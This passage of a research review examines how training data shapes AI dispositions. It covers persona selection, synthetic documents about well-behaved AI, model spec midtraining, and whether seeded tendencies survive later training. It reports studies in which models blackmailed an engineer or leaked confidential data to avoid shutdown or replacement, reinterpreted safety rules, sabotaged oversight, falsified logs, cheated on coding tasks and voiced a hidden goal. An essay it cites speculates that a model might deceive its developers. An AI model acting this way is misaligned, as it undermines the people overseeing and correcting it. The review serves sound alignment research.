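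The biological experiments somewhat support relying on this barrier. Maiwald and colleagues' models mostly needed data from a viral family to predict it well, and Evo 2 improved little on a genus whose relatives it had trained on. Filtering should therefore work best when combined with controls on who can obtain the data. Righetti and colleagues recommend such controls for new datasets on dangerous viruses, since restricting sequences that are already public would achieve little.

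A delay is also worth more if people use it to fix problems. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue that holding back a model's release matters only if institutions do this in the meantime, for instance by updating the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders. The same applies to filtering training data. A weekend is too short for such work, but the months or years an attacker might need to gather the missing data could be enough.

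## Adding documents to change how a model behaves

Developers who want to change a model's dispositions usually add text to its training data, but one early experiment only labelled the existing text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues scored passages of training text for faults such as toxic language, and put a marker before each to show whether it was good or bad. The model learned from both kinds, and users could request the good kind by starting a prompt with the good marker. In small models, this reduced unwanted output by up to about a factor of ten. Later researchers have written new documents about how AI systems behave.

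### The assistant as a character

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot by giving it a conversation between a user and an assistant and having it write the assistant's next turn. To do this well, the model has to predict what an AI assistant would say. Whatever it has learned about AI, from news reports to science fiction, can affect that prediction.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea, which it credits to many earlier writers. On this account, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and earlier chatbots. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. Each training example counts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

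The starting point matters for the same reason that a Bayesian learner's prior does. Suppose the Assistant could be a faithful character or a scheming one, and both would give the same helpful answer to a question about tax. Training on even a thousand such answers would not change the odds between the two characters. The Assistant's response to learning that someone plans to shut it down would then depend on the odds left by pretraining. Documents about AI systems that accept being shut down would shift those odds towards the faithful character.

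Some evidence for the account comes from Marks and colleagues, who began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". Its post-training probably didn't reward that goal, but an AI that turns the world into paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Other evidence comes from models' internal activity, where researchers have found a direction that tracks how assistant-like a model's current character is. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human professionals.

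Other behaviour fits the persona account less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself, which people on the internet rarely do. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the model trying but failing to play the Assistant well. They may be right, but the persona account becomes hard to refute if every un-humanlike answer can be explained this way. They are also unsure whether all of an AI assistant's goals belong to the character. If the underlying network had goals of its own, documents about admirable AI systems might improve the character without changing those goals.

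### Self-fulfilling misalignment

If the Assistant inherits traits from the AI characters in its training data, then stories about murderous computers and technical papers warning about deceptive AI could make real AI systems behave worse. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where a misaligned system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. They take the term from Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher, who described the idea as "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

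Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The baseline started from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model. For another model, a blocklist removed most text about AI. It flagged any document that named an AI company or a fictional AI such as HAL 9000, or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous", which amounted to 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. The remaining two models were trained on all the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 per cent of all tokens. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

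The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions based on published work on AI safety. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The misaligned option always offers something useful for almost any goal an AI might have, such as resources or survival.

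Articles, essays and podcasts were the basis for 2,671 of the questions. For each of these questions, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI behaved well in a similar situation and about as many in which one behaved badly. The documents included news reports, lectures and film plots. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned option, averaged over eight versions of the prompt. For the last column, every model had the same post-training and a system prompt (a standing instruction) that described it as helpful, honest and harmless. The rows for late additions come from extra models that received the documents only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens after it.

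| Change to the data | Matched questions | Textbook questions | Matched, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| AI text filtered out | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Bad examples throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Bad examples in midtraining | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Bad examples at the very end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Good examples throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Good examples in midtraining | 6 | 4 | 14 |
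| Good examples at the very end | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Good examples helped by far the most. They cut misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent before post-training. After post-training, the model that received them throughout still made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline.

The evidence that bad examples do harm is more mixed. Bad examples spread throughout training raised the rate by six points on matched questions but did not raise it on the textbook ones. After post-training, the model that received them did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. They have no explanation for why the same model became less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still receiving bad examples. Marks and colleagues cite the study as showing that descriptions of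 malign AI lead to a more malign assistant after post-training, but this was true only of the models that received those descriptions late.

The comparison after post-training also needs some care, because the safety examples in the post-training data mostly dealt with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, rather than AI systems seeking power. Two other open models of about the same size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, scored 8 and 13 per cent with the same system prompt but without these documents. So the added documents improved on weak safety training, and it is less clear how much they would add to good safety training.

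Adding good examples also lowered the average score on seven ability tests, from 49 per cent to 45 when the documents ran throughout training and to 47 when they came late. The loss varied by test. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, the score dropped from 66 to 55, not far above guessing. The late additions lowered the MMLU score from 53 to 47. Tice and colleagues think part of the loss may come from disturbing a web corpus that its makers had tuned for several of these tests. They could afford only one training run per model, so some of it may also be chance.

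### Why adding good examples beat removing bad ones

A model trained without text about AI still has to choose an answer when asked how an AI would act, but it has little to base that answer on. On personality tests, the filtered model's answers moved towards random guessing, which suggests that it had only a vague idea of how an AI behaves. The added documents that show good AI behavior often describe an AI that considers the harmful option and decides against it, which deleting text cannot teach a model to do.

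The synthetic documents were also almost entirely about particular AIs making particular decisions. Ordinary writing about AI seldom describes such decisions and instead covers products, share prices and films. The synthetic documents made up about 1 per cent of the tokens, but they probably contained most of the text in which an AI faces a temptation like those in the test.

Filtering added little once the training data included the good examples. A model with both had a rate of 4 per cent before post-training and 7 per cent afterwards, compared with 9 per cent at both stages for a model with the good examples alone. This is useful for developers, who may want their models to know about AI risks so that they can help research them.

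### How close were the documents to the test?

Around 2,800 documents per question is a large number, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the similarity between the documents and the questions may be the main reason for the effect. They also tried adding two sets of fiction unrelated to the questions. One consisted of classic stories rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The other followed a virtuous entity whose only name was a special token. Both sets worked much less well than the targeted documents. However, Tice and colleagues point out that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of similarity either.

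The rate on the textbook questions fell from 40 to 6 per cent although nobody had written documents for them, which answers part of the objection. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about many of the same dangers. The bad option is also easy to recognize. GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1 per cent of the time under the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The experiment therefore shows that the tendency carries over to new questions of a familiar kind, but not that a model would behave well when it has to notice the dilemma for itself, halfway through a long task. Broad personality traits such as extraversion hardly changed, and the good examples didn't protect the models when the researchers later fine-tuned them on narrowly harmful advice.

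### Two values from the same examples

In post-training, a set of example answers usually fits many different values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using midtraining to teach the model from synthetic documents about its model spec, the developer's written description of how the model should behave and why.

The first experiment used two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each with its own spec. Both specs contained the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. Each copy trained on documents about its own spec, and then both trained on the same chats, in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The copy with the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy with the American spec took more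 pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The chats were the same, so only the documents can explain the difference. This is the cleanest evidence so far that added text can act as an inductive bias, determining what a model concludes from later, ambiguous examples. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese chats, so the two kinds of training seem to work together.

Li and colleagues then tested models acting on their own in a scenario where the model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this through harmful actions such as leaking confidential data. The spec for this experiment explained why a fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained the models on the documents, then fine-tuned them only on conversations with a single question and answer.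 Misaligned behaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent in the open model Qwen2.5-32B, and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B, also an open model. Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48 and 14 per cent, respectively.

The objection about closeness also applies here, though less strongly. The documents discussed self-preservation, which the test measures, but the test looked very different from the fine-tuning conversations.

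A more practical limit is that enough ordinary fine-tuning can produce similar results without the documents. With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples for similar results. But when Qwen3-32B was fine-tuned on up to 80,000 examples with written reasoning, it showed almost no misaligned behaviour with or without the documents. The test may just have become too easy, or the documents may matter less to developers who can do a great deal of post-training.

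### Rules and reasons

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a spec with the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the reasons for them, and the third split them into many more detailed rules, matching the second in length. Both longer versions led to better behaviour than the bare rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20 per cent of cases with the bare rules, 12 per cent with the more detailed rules and 2 per cent with reasons.

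In a fictional test, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to safety training that had consisted almost entirely of chats. They think that when a model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI. This explanation fits the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one such test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

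To help fill the gap, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents before any chat training. Some discussed Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and others were fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories did not target blackmail. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations and described what the character thought and felt as it set a boundary or dealt with criticism. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced bad behaviour by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. This is better evidence of broad effects than Tice and colleagues' matched documents provide. Tice and colleagues, however, got poor results from fiction. The difference could be because Kutasov and colleagues used more capable models or because their stories explain the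 character's reasons.

Researchers also used chat transcripts to test whether examples of good behaviour work better when they include the assistant's reasons. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a temptation very similar to those in the test. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

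In an even better set of chats, which looked nothing like the test, a user describes their own ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of imitation test scenarios, and brought the rate down to about 1 per cent. However, much of the gain came from editing. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 per cent. In data like this, it is hard to separate the effect of good reasons from the effect of good writing.

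The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through a round of reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model. The tasks were meant to encourage harmless behaviour, so this was not a severe test. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating.

### From the first token, or near the end?

Adding documents late takes much less compute, because a developer can try many versions on one pretrained model. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model that received good examples only in the final billion tokens, with about a tenth as much synthetic text, still kept at least nine tenths of the benefit after post-training. The model that received them only in midtraining kept about four fifths with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt and about half with no system prompt.

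In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10 per cent of existing documents instead of writing whole new ones. A language model wrote each comment by judging the preceding text against a constitution, and a special marker signalled the switch to the assistant's voice. About half of the annotated text was harmful. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55 per cent to the training text.

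The researchers trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, with the comments throughout, at the end, both or not at all, and then gave them all the same post-training. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model with comments throughout chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with comments only at the end, which did no better than a model with none. The model with comments throughout also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among values, while the others favoured learning and creativity. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal.

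In smaller models trained on a fifth as much data, the gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. Minder and colleagues conclude that small experiments may underestimate the value of starting early. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because they tested two model sizes with one run of each.

The two studies may disagree because they added different things. Tice and colleagues' documents describe what an AI does in situations much like those in the test, and a model can perhaps learn that late in training. Minder and colleagues' comments apply general principles to unrelated web pages, so the model has to generalize further to handle the dilemmas. The work at Anthropic shows that late documents can have large effects on more capable models, but nobody there compared them with the same documents added from the start of pretraining. For now, a developer has good reason to try late documents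 first, but little evidence on how much more effective starting early would be in a large model.

### Knowing about a trait without showing it

A model can learn from documents what character it is supposed to have and still not behave that way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team saw this when it tried to train a list of good traits into Gemini 3 Flash. The team midtrained the model on forum threads, emails, blog posts and research papers written as if Gemini already had the traits. It then fine-tuned the model on chats in which the assistant showed the traits without mentioning them. Early versions could name the traits when asked for important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

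The team tested behaviour in four ways:

- whether the model, acting as a therapist, would endorse the delusions of a simulated client
- whether it would break rules to meet a performance target
- whether it would take harmful actions when facing replacement or a conflict over its goals
- whether another AI could push it into violating a trait over five turns of conversation

The chats improved results on all four tests. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from the chats. But the team spent many weeks on midtraining without success, and its models often lost a good deal of general ability. It eventually got better results by starting from a model that had not yet had chat training. Developers therefore can't assume that adding documents will improve a model's behaviour.

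Other results suggest that the documents work only if something connects the assistant to the character in them. Minder and colleagues' early comments reduced risky choices only when the post-training answers matched the character in the comments. In another test, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early comments still cited such articles about a fifth as often as it would have without the removal, while the model without comments never did. In a related result, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

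Documents and chats can also teach a model things their writers didn't intend. Google DeepMind's team wrote chats in which the assistant asked for clarification when it was sensible to, and the model began asking for it all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?". If every situation in the data calls for a trait, a model can lower its loss just as well by showing the trait everywhere as by learning when it fits. The team's documents had a similar flaw. In many of them, a person gets annoyed with Gemini and then realizes it was right. The team now uses a language model to look for such patterns across large batches of data before training.

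## How much of an added tendency survives later training

After training on seeded documents, a model usually goes through post-training, and often fine-tuning for a particular customer or task. Each stage can weaken the tendency the documents added.

### Order in a model with one parameter

Rosati and colleagues illustrate the effect of order with a model whose single parameter, θ, is also its output. It starts at zero. One training example has the target Y, which is either +1 or −1, and every other example has the target zero. With the loss ½(θ − target)² and a step size η, each step moves θ a fraction η of the way towards the current target. If the unusual example comes at position i of T, counting from zero, training ends at

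θ = η(1 − η)^(T − i − 1) Y

If training runs for 100 steps with a step size of 0.1, the last example leaves a trace of 0.1, while the first leaves about 0.000003 because each of the 99 later steps removes a tenth of what remains of it.

Even the tiny trace has the same sign as Y, so anyone who could read the parameter exactly would know which example the model had seen. But the trace has almost no effect on the output and barely helps the model relearn. At the same step size, the model takes 22 more steps to get within 0.1 of Y if the example came first, and 21 if it came last.

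Every later example in this model directly counteracts the first one, but large networks need not behave so simply. To a first approximation, each later step multiplies a small early change in the parameters by I − ηH, where η is the learning rate and H is the curvature of the later loss. The change shrinks in directions where that loss curves upwards and persists where it is flat. Later steps can also redirect it. A seeded attitude to being shut down could therefore survive a lot of training on mathematics, provided that training doesn't disturb the parameters the attitude depends on.

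Rosati and colleagues also varied the order of training data for a small language model with 160 million parameters, keeping the amount of training on a target task fixed but changing where it fell in a stream of other data. The later the target-task training came, the less fine-tuning the model tended to need to recover the task.

### Early training that sticks

Image classifiers can show the opposite pattern, in which early training matters most. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes networks that trained first on degraded images and never fully caught up, however long they later trained on good ones. It compares this to the critical periods of young animals, when a sensory deficit can cause permanent impairment. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds such periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and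 the effects are stronger in deeper networks. A model with one parameter can't show this pattern because it has no depth.

The damage may be less permanent than it looked. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the original result, then removed almost all of the damage by resetting the learning rate, or step size, when the good images arrived. In the standard set-up, the learning rate falls by 3 per cent with every pass over the data, so after 100 passes over bad images it is below 5 per cent of its starting value and the network can change only in very small steps. Resetting worked less well when only some classes of image had been degraded. The network still confused those classes even when its overall accuracy was high. This case is closer to seeding, which usually concerns one subject.

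These experiments are about a capability, learning to see. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, instead varied when models received material meant to change a disposition. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter language models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusals. One model received this material from the start, another after 20 per cent of the tokens, and a third after 60 per cent. A fourth never received it.

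With ordinary sampling, the models that started seeing safety documents 20 or 60 per cent of the way through pretraining were the safest right after pretraining, and the one that saw only safe text was the least safe. In a variant that also marked harmful text with a special token, the researchers could steer the model away from continuations likely to trigger the marker. This steering worked best when the safety documents were included from the beginning. After harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 20 per cent did well, but the paper is inconsistent about whether 0 or 60 per cent was the better alternative. A later start also meant fewer safety documents, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Still, some models did better with fewer of these documents, which counts against a simple rule that earlier is better.

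### Springing back

Another possibility is that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining because there was so much of it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weaker spring further. In their theory, a small disturbance changes the model's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

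|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Here |D| is the size of a dataset, and Δ is the change in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model and that dataset. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, fine-tuning on something else changes the model's divergence from the alignment data about 1,000 times as much as its divergence from the pretraining data.

The theory treats the model as an ideal compressor of all its data at once, so it ignores the order in which the model sees the data. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues consider its main theoretical weakness. Their experiments are therefore more useful than the factor of 1,000.

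In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples were safer or more positive at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe or less positive than the others. The early drop was steeper in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining data.

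In another experiment, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at successive points during fine-tuning and trained each copy on another's answers. Training a later copy on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than the reverse, which they take as evidence that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves forward. But the two directions used different answers, and the loss may have been lower because the earlier copy's answers were more predictable. Some of the differences were also tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

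Elasticity could help seeding if the behaviour a model returns to includes the seeded tendency. After harmless fine-tuning, Tice and colleagues' models drifted back towards their midtraining behaviour, which improved the models that had received only good examples.

How much of an added tendency survives probably depends on the content of the later training data as well as the amount. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that some fine-tuning examples push an aligned model back toward its pre-alignment behavior more strongly than others. The strongest effect comes from examples whose answers differ most from what the aligned model would have predicted.

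### Seeding before reasoning training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers made three versions from a pretrained model of that size. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems (around 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of documents about badly behaved ones. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so it would not hide the effect of the documents.

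The three models ranked as expected on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, with the model trained on good documents scoring best and the one trained on bad documents scoring worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents.

Most of the difference between the two kinds of document disappeared in chat tests. These tests covered deception in contexts taken from real ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, sabotage of oversight and several other behaviours. The model seeded with good documents did clearly better than the one seeded with bad documents only on a blackmail scenario, and did clearly worse on a set of hard moral trade-offs. Both seeded models matched or beat the unseeded one on every chat test.

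The three models were also indistinguishable on average in agentic tests of secret rule-breaking and of cheating on impossible coding tasks. The model trained on good documents was best at avoiding collusion and falsified logs, but worst at verifying long documents.

If the documents worked by telling the model what sort of character it is, the two sets should have had opposite effects. OpenAI hypothesises that both sets made alignment failures more salient, which may have helped the model learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. That would explain the chat results.

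Defenders of seeding can point out that the gap on the multiple-choice questions survived a lot of reinforcement learning. The test also used only one kind of document, added only in midtraining, and OpenAI acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few. Leaving out safety training made the comparison cleaner but removed examples through which the documents might have affected the model. Model spec midtraining, for instance, got its results by pairing documents with later examples of good answers.

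### The Charter and the cheapest crew

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those later examples are imperfect. They invented a shipping world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, and wrote documents that describe such dispatchers as having one of two motives.

Under the first motive, the dispatcher follows a Charter. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has done fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, and three further rules break ties. The Charter does not mention money. Under the second motive, the dispatcher maximizes profit by choosing the crew with the lowest total quote.

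The main experiments used GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive, mixed with ordinary text, and then gave it basic training as an assistant. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the correct one under the Charter, so the answers fitted both motives. In some versions, they replaced 164 of these (2 per cent) with assignments in which the two motives led to different crews and the answer fitted only one motive.

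The table shows how often each model then chose the Charter's crew when the two motives called for different crews.

| Documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Profit, 190 million tokens | 5% | 0% | 38% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |

With only ambiguous examples, the documents had a large effect. The Charter model chose the Charter's crew 90 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. But 164 conflicting examples cut the Charter model's rate from 90 to 13 per cent, and using five times as many document tokens raised it only to 17 per cent. The paper gives three different token counts for the conflicting examples (45,000, 80,000 and, in an appendix, 180,000), all less than a tenth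 of one per cent of the seeded text.

The profit model kept more of its added preference. Baines and colleagues describe that preference as reversed too, but the model still chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time and the Charter's crew 38 per cent.

A Bayesian learner would do much the same as the Charter model. The ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well, so they would not change the learner's odds. Suppose the documents had set the odds at a million to one in favour of the Charter, and each conflicting example was only 1.2 times as probable under the profit motive. After 164 of them, the odds would be about ten million to one in favour of profit. The examples also stated the answer in exactly the format of the test. The documents were memos, blog posts and other prose, and only about half of them worked through particular cases. Without any seeding, 164 examples favouring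 the Charter raised Charter choices from 37 to 77 per cent, which was about three quarters of the gain from 190 million tokens of documents.

On this view, the model was right to follow the conflicting examples, since they were the only evidence about what to do when the motives conflict. Defenders of seeding have a harder time explaining the result for a mixture in which 10 per cent of the examples favoured the Charter, 10 per cent favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. Most of the documents' effect disappeared, even though the examples were balanced and the documents might have decided which motive the model followed.

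### Rules that no example demonstrates

Developers hope that documents will teach models what to do in situations their examples leave out. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on assignments that always followed the Charter but never depended on two of its seven rules for choosing a crew. Models trained with and without the Charter documents learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On the other two, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

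Part of that gain came from worked examples inside the documents. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that worked through the two rules with ones that only described them. In a smaller Gemma model, they removed the worked examples for every rule and went back to ambiguous fine-tuning. Charter choices rose from 22 per cent without seeding to 37 per cent with these documents, compared with 65 per cent with the usual ones. Seeding may therefore depend heavily on demonstrations, which would be a problem for behaviour that nobody can demonstrate in advance.

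Models can also follow a rule less often after later training that doesn't demonstrate it. Baines and colleagues wrote documents about an imaginary programming language, Python 4, and fine-tuned models on programs that used four of its rules but not another four. In GLM-4.5-Air, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76 to 91 per cent over 1,024 examples, while use of the others fell from 75 to 50 per cent. One of the omitted rules was to write "AND" in capitals, which the model did 65 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 22 per cent afterwards.

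### Reinforcement learning, and what the model says

The effect also depended on the post-training method. In a newer Gemma model, the Charter documents raised Charter choices by 34 per cent after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 per cent after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it often still used the Charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, but then picked the cheapest crew.

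A developer could not have told from interviews alone which GLM-4.5-Air model followed the Charter 90 per cent of the time and which followed it 13 per cent of the time. When Baines and colleagues compared the two, the models did about equally well on a quiz about the Charter, recited its rules about as often and were about equally likely to say they would put a fairness rule before profit.

Baines and colleagues also repeated earlier work on model spec midtraining. They ran their version of the cheese experiment on six models, with two values each, and found a clear interaction between documents and chats in only about half of the 12 cases. The original result is therefore less general than it first seemed.

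Their other replication is more favourable to seeding. When 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of misaligned behaviour was 31 per cent with the documents and 65 per cent without them. At 20 per cent contradictory examples, the seeded model's rate was back to that of an ordinary chat model. So the documents can reduce the effect of bad examples, at least when there are few of them.

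The Charter results come mainly from one simple task, usually with one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues also followed public recipes, and expect leading developers have better ones. But the weakness appeared in three models of different sizes, and 2 per cent of the examples in a large post-training dataset could easily favour the wrong motive.

### Compassion for animals

Unrelated training can also remove the advantage of seeding. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that linked helpful AI assistants with concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals and scored them on 26 animal welfare questions.

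| Unrelated examples | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document model's lead shrank from 36 points to half a point. Part of the change came from the other model, which improved by 11 points without further training on animal-related data. Test scores depend on skill at answering questions as well as compassion, so they are an imperfect measure of disposition. The original lead is also hard to interpret because the document model was trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other on only 0.19 million.

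Some effects lasted longer. In a separate comparison, a model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards people than one trained on documents about urban density, and still did after instruction training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that Tice and colleagues' seeding survived later training better. They suspect this is because Tice and colleagues seeded models before any chat training, while their own model was already an assistant. The order of the stages can't be the whole explanation, because in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiments that started from a base model, ordinary instruction training still greatly reduced compassion, while reinforcement learning from another model's feedback did not.

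### Would a capable model see through the documents?

A seeded tendency might also fail because the model works out where it came from. The online essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that language models are good at inferring how a text was produced, and that synthetic stories about friendly AI stand out because nothing else in the corpus refers to them. A capable model might conclude that its makers invented part of its picture of the world because they didn't trust it. It might then adopt a character familiar from fiction, the rebel who turns on the people who built a false world around him, and deceive its developers. The essay calls this idea speculative.

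Models can recognize synthetic documents written to implant false facts. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B rated most such documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning. Training the model on the synthetic documents still implanted the false facts, and it then rated documents on the same subject as more realistic. Revising the documents made a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, more likely to call them synthetic.

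Commenters on the essay cite this work as evidence that a document's apparent source has little effect on what a model learns from it. One adds that awareness would probably come too late, because the model has no settled view of its own situation during pretraining. By the time it does, the documents have already given post-training a good starting point. The model would also have learned from many other synthetic texts, so it would have little reason to single these out.

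The essay replies that the experiments on implanted facts used about 20 million tokens, while alignment pretraining used 11 billion. Those experiments also found that implanted beliefs are brittle when they contradict basic knowledge of the world. As models learn more about the world, more of the seeded material might contradict what they know. A personality that forms in post-training could also draw on what the model had learned earlier about which texts were real.

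The disagreement is partly about models that don't exist yet, but both sides support the easy precaution of telling the model, in the training data, that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. One of the commenters doubts that this would make seeding any less effective. Developers could check by training two models on the same stories, one with the explanation and one without. They could also write about principles instead of inventing facts, as the essay says Claude's constitution does. Giving more weight to real documents would avoid the problem altogether, though there may not be enough of them.

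### When seeding lasts

Seeding is most likely to last when the seeded documents specify a motive that later training leaves ambiguous. A developer can improve the odds by searching the post-training data for cases where the intended motive and a plausible rival lead to different actions, and correcting those that reward the rival. These cases deserve more attention than the majority, where both motives lead to the same action, because they train the model to follow one motive over the other.

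The documents or the later examples also need to demonstrate each important rule, and the demonstrations should resemble the situations the model will face. The developer then has to test the model's behavior after the last stage of training, because a model can stop following a rule while still producing text that endorses it.

It is less clear whether adding a tendency earlier in training would make it harder to remove. Baines and colleagues added all their documents after pretraining, so the model had learned the tendency fairly recently when it was trained on their conflicting examples. Repeating the test on a model trained on the same documents throughout pretraining would show whether a tendency learned earlier lasts any longer.

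## When small or harmless-looking data has large effects

Neither the amount of training data on a subject nor the content of each document reliably predicts what a model will learn. In the shipping experiments, 164 conflicting examples reversed the effect of 190 million tokens of documents, but a reader could see what those examples would teach the model. In other experiments, what the data teaches is much harder to spot.

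### Insecure code

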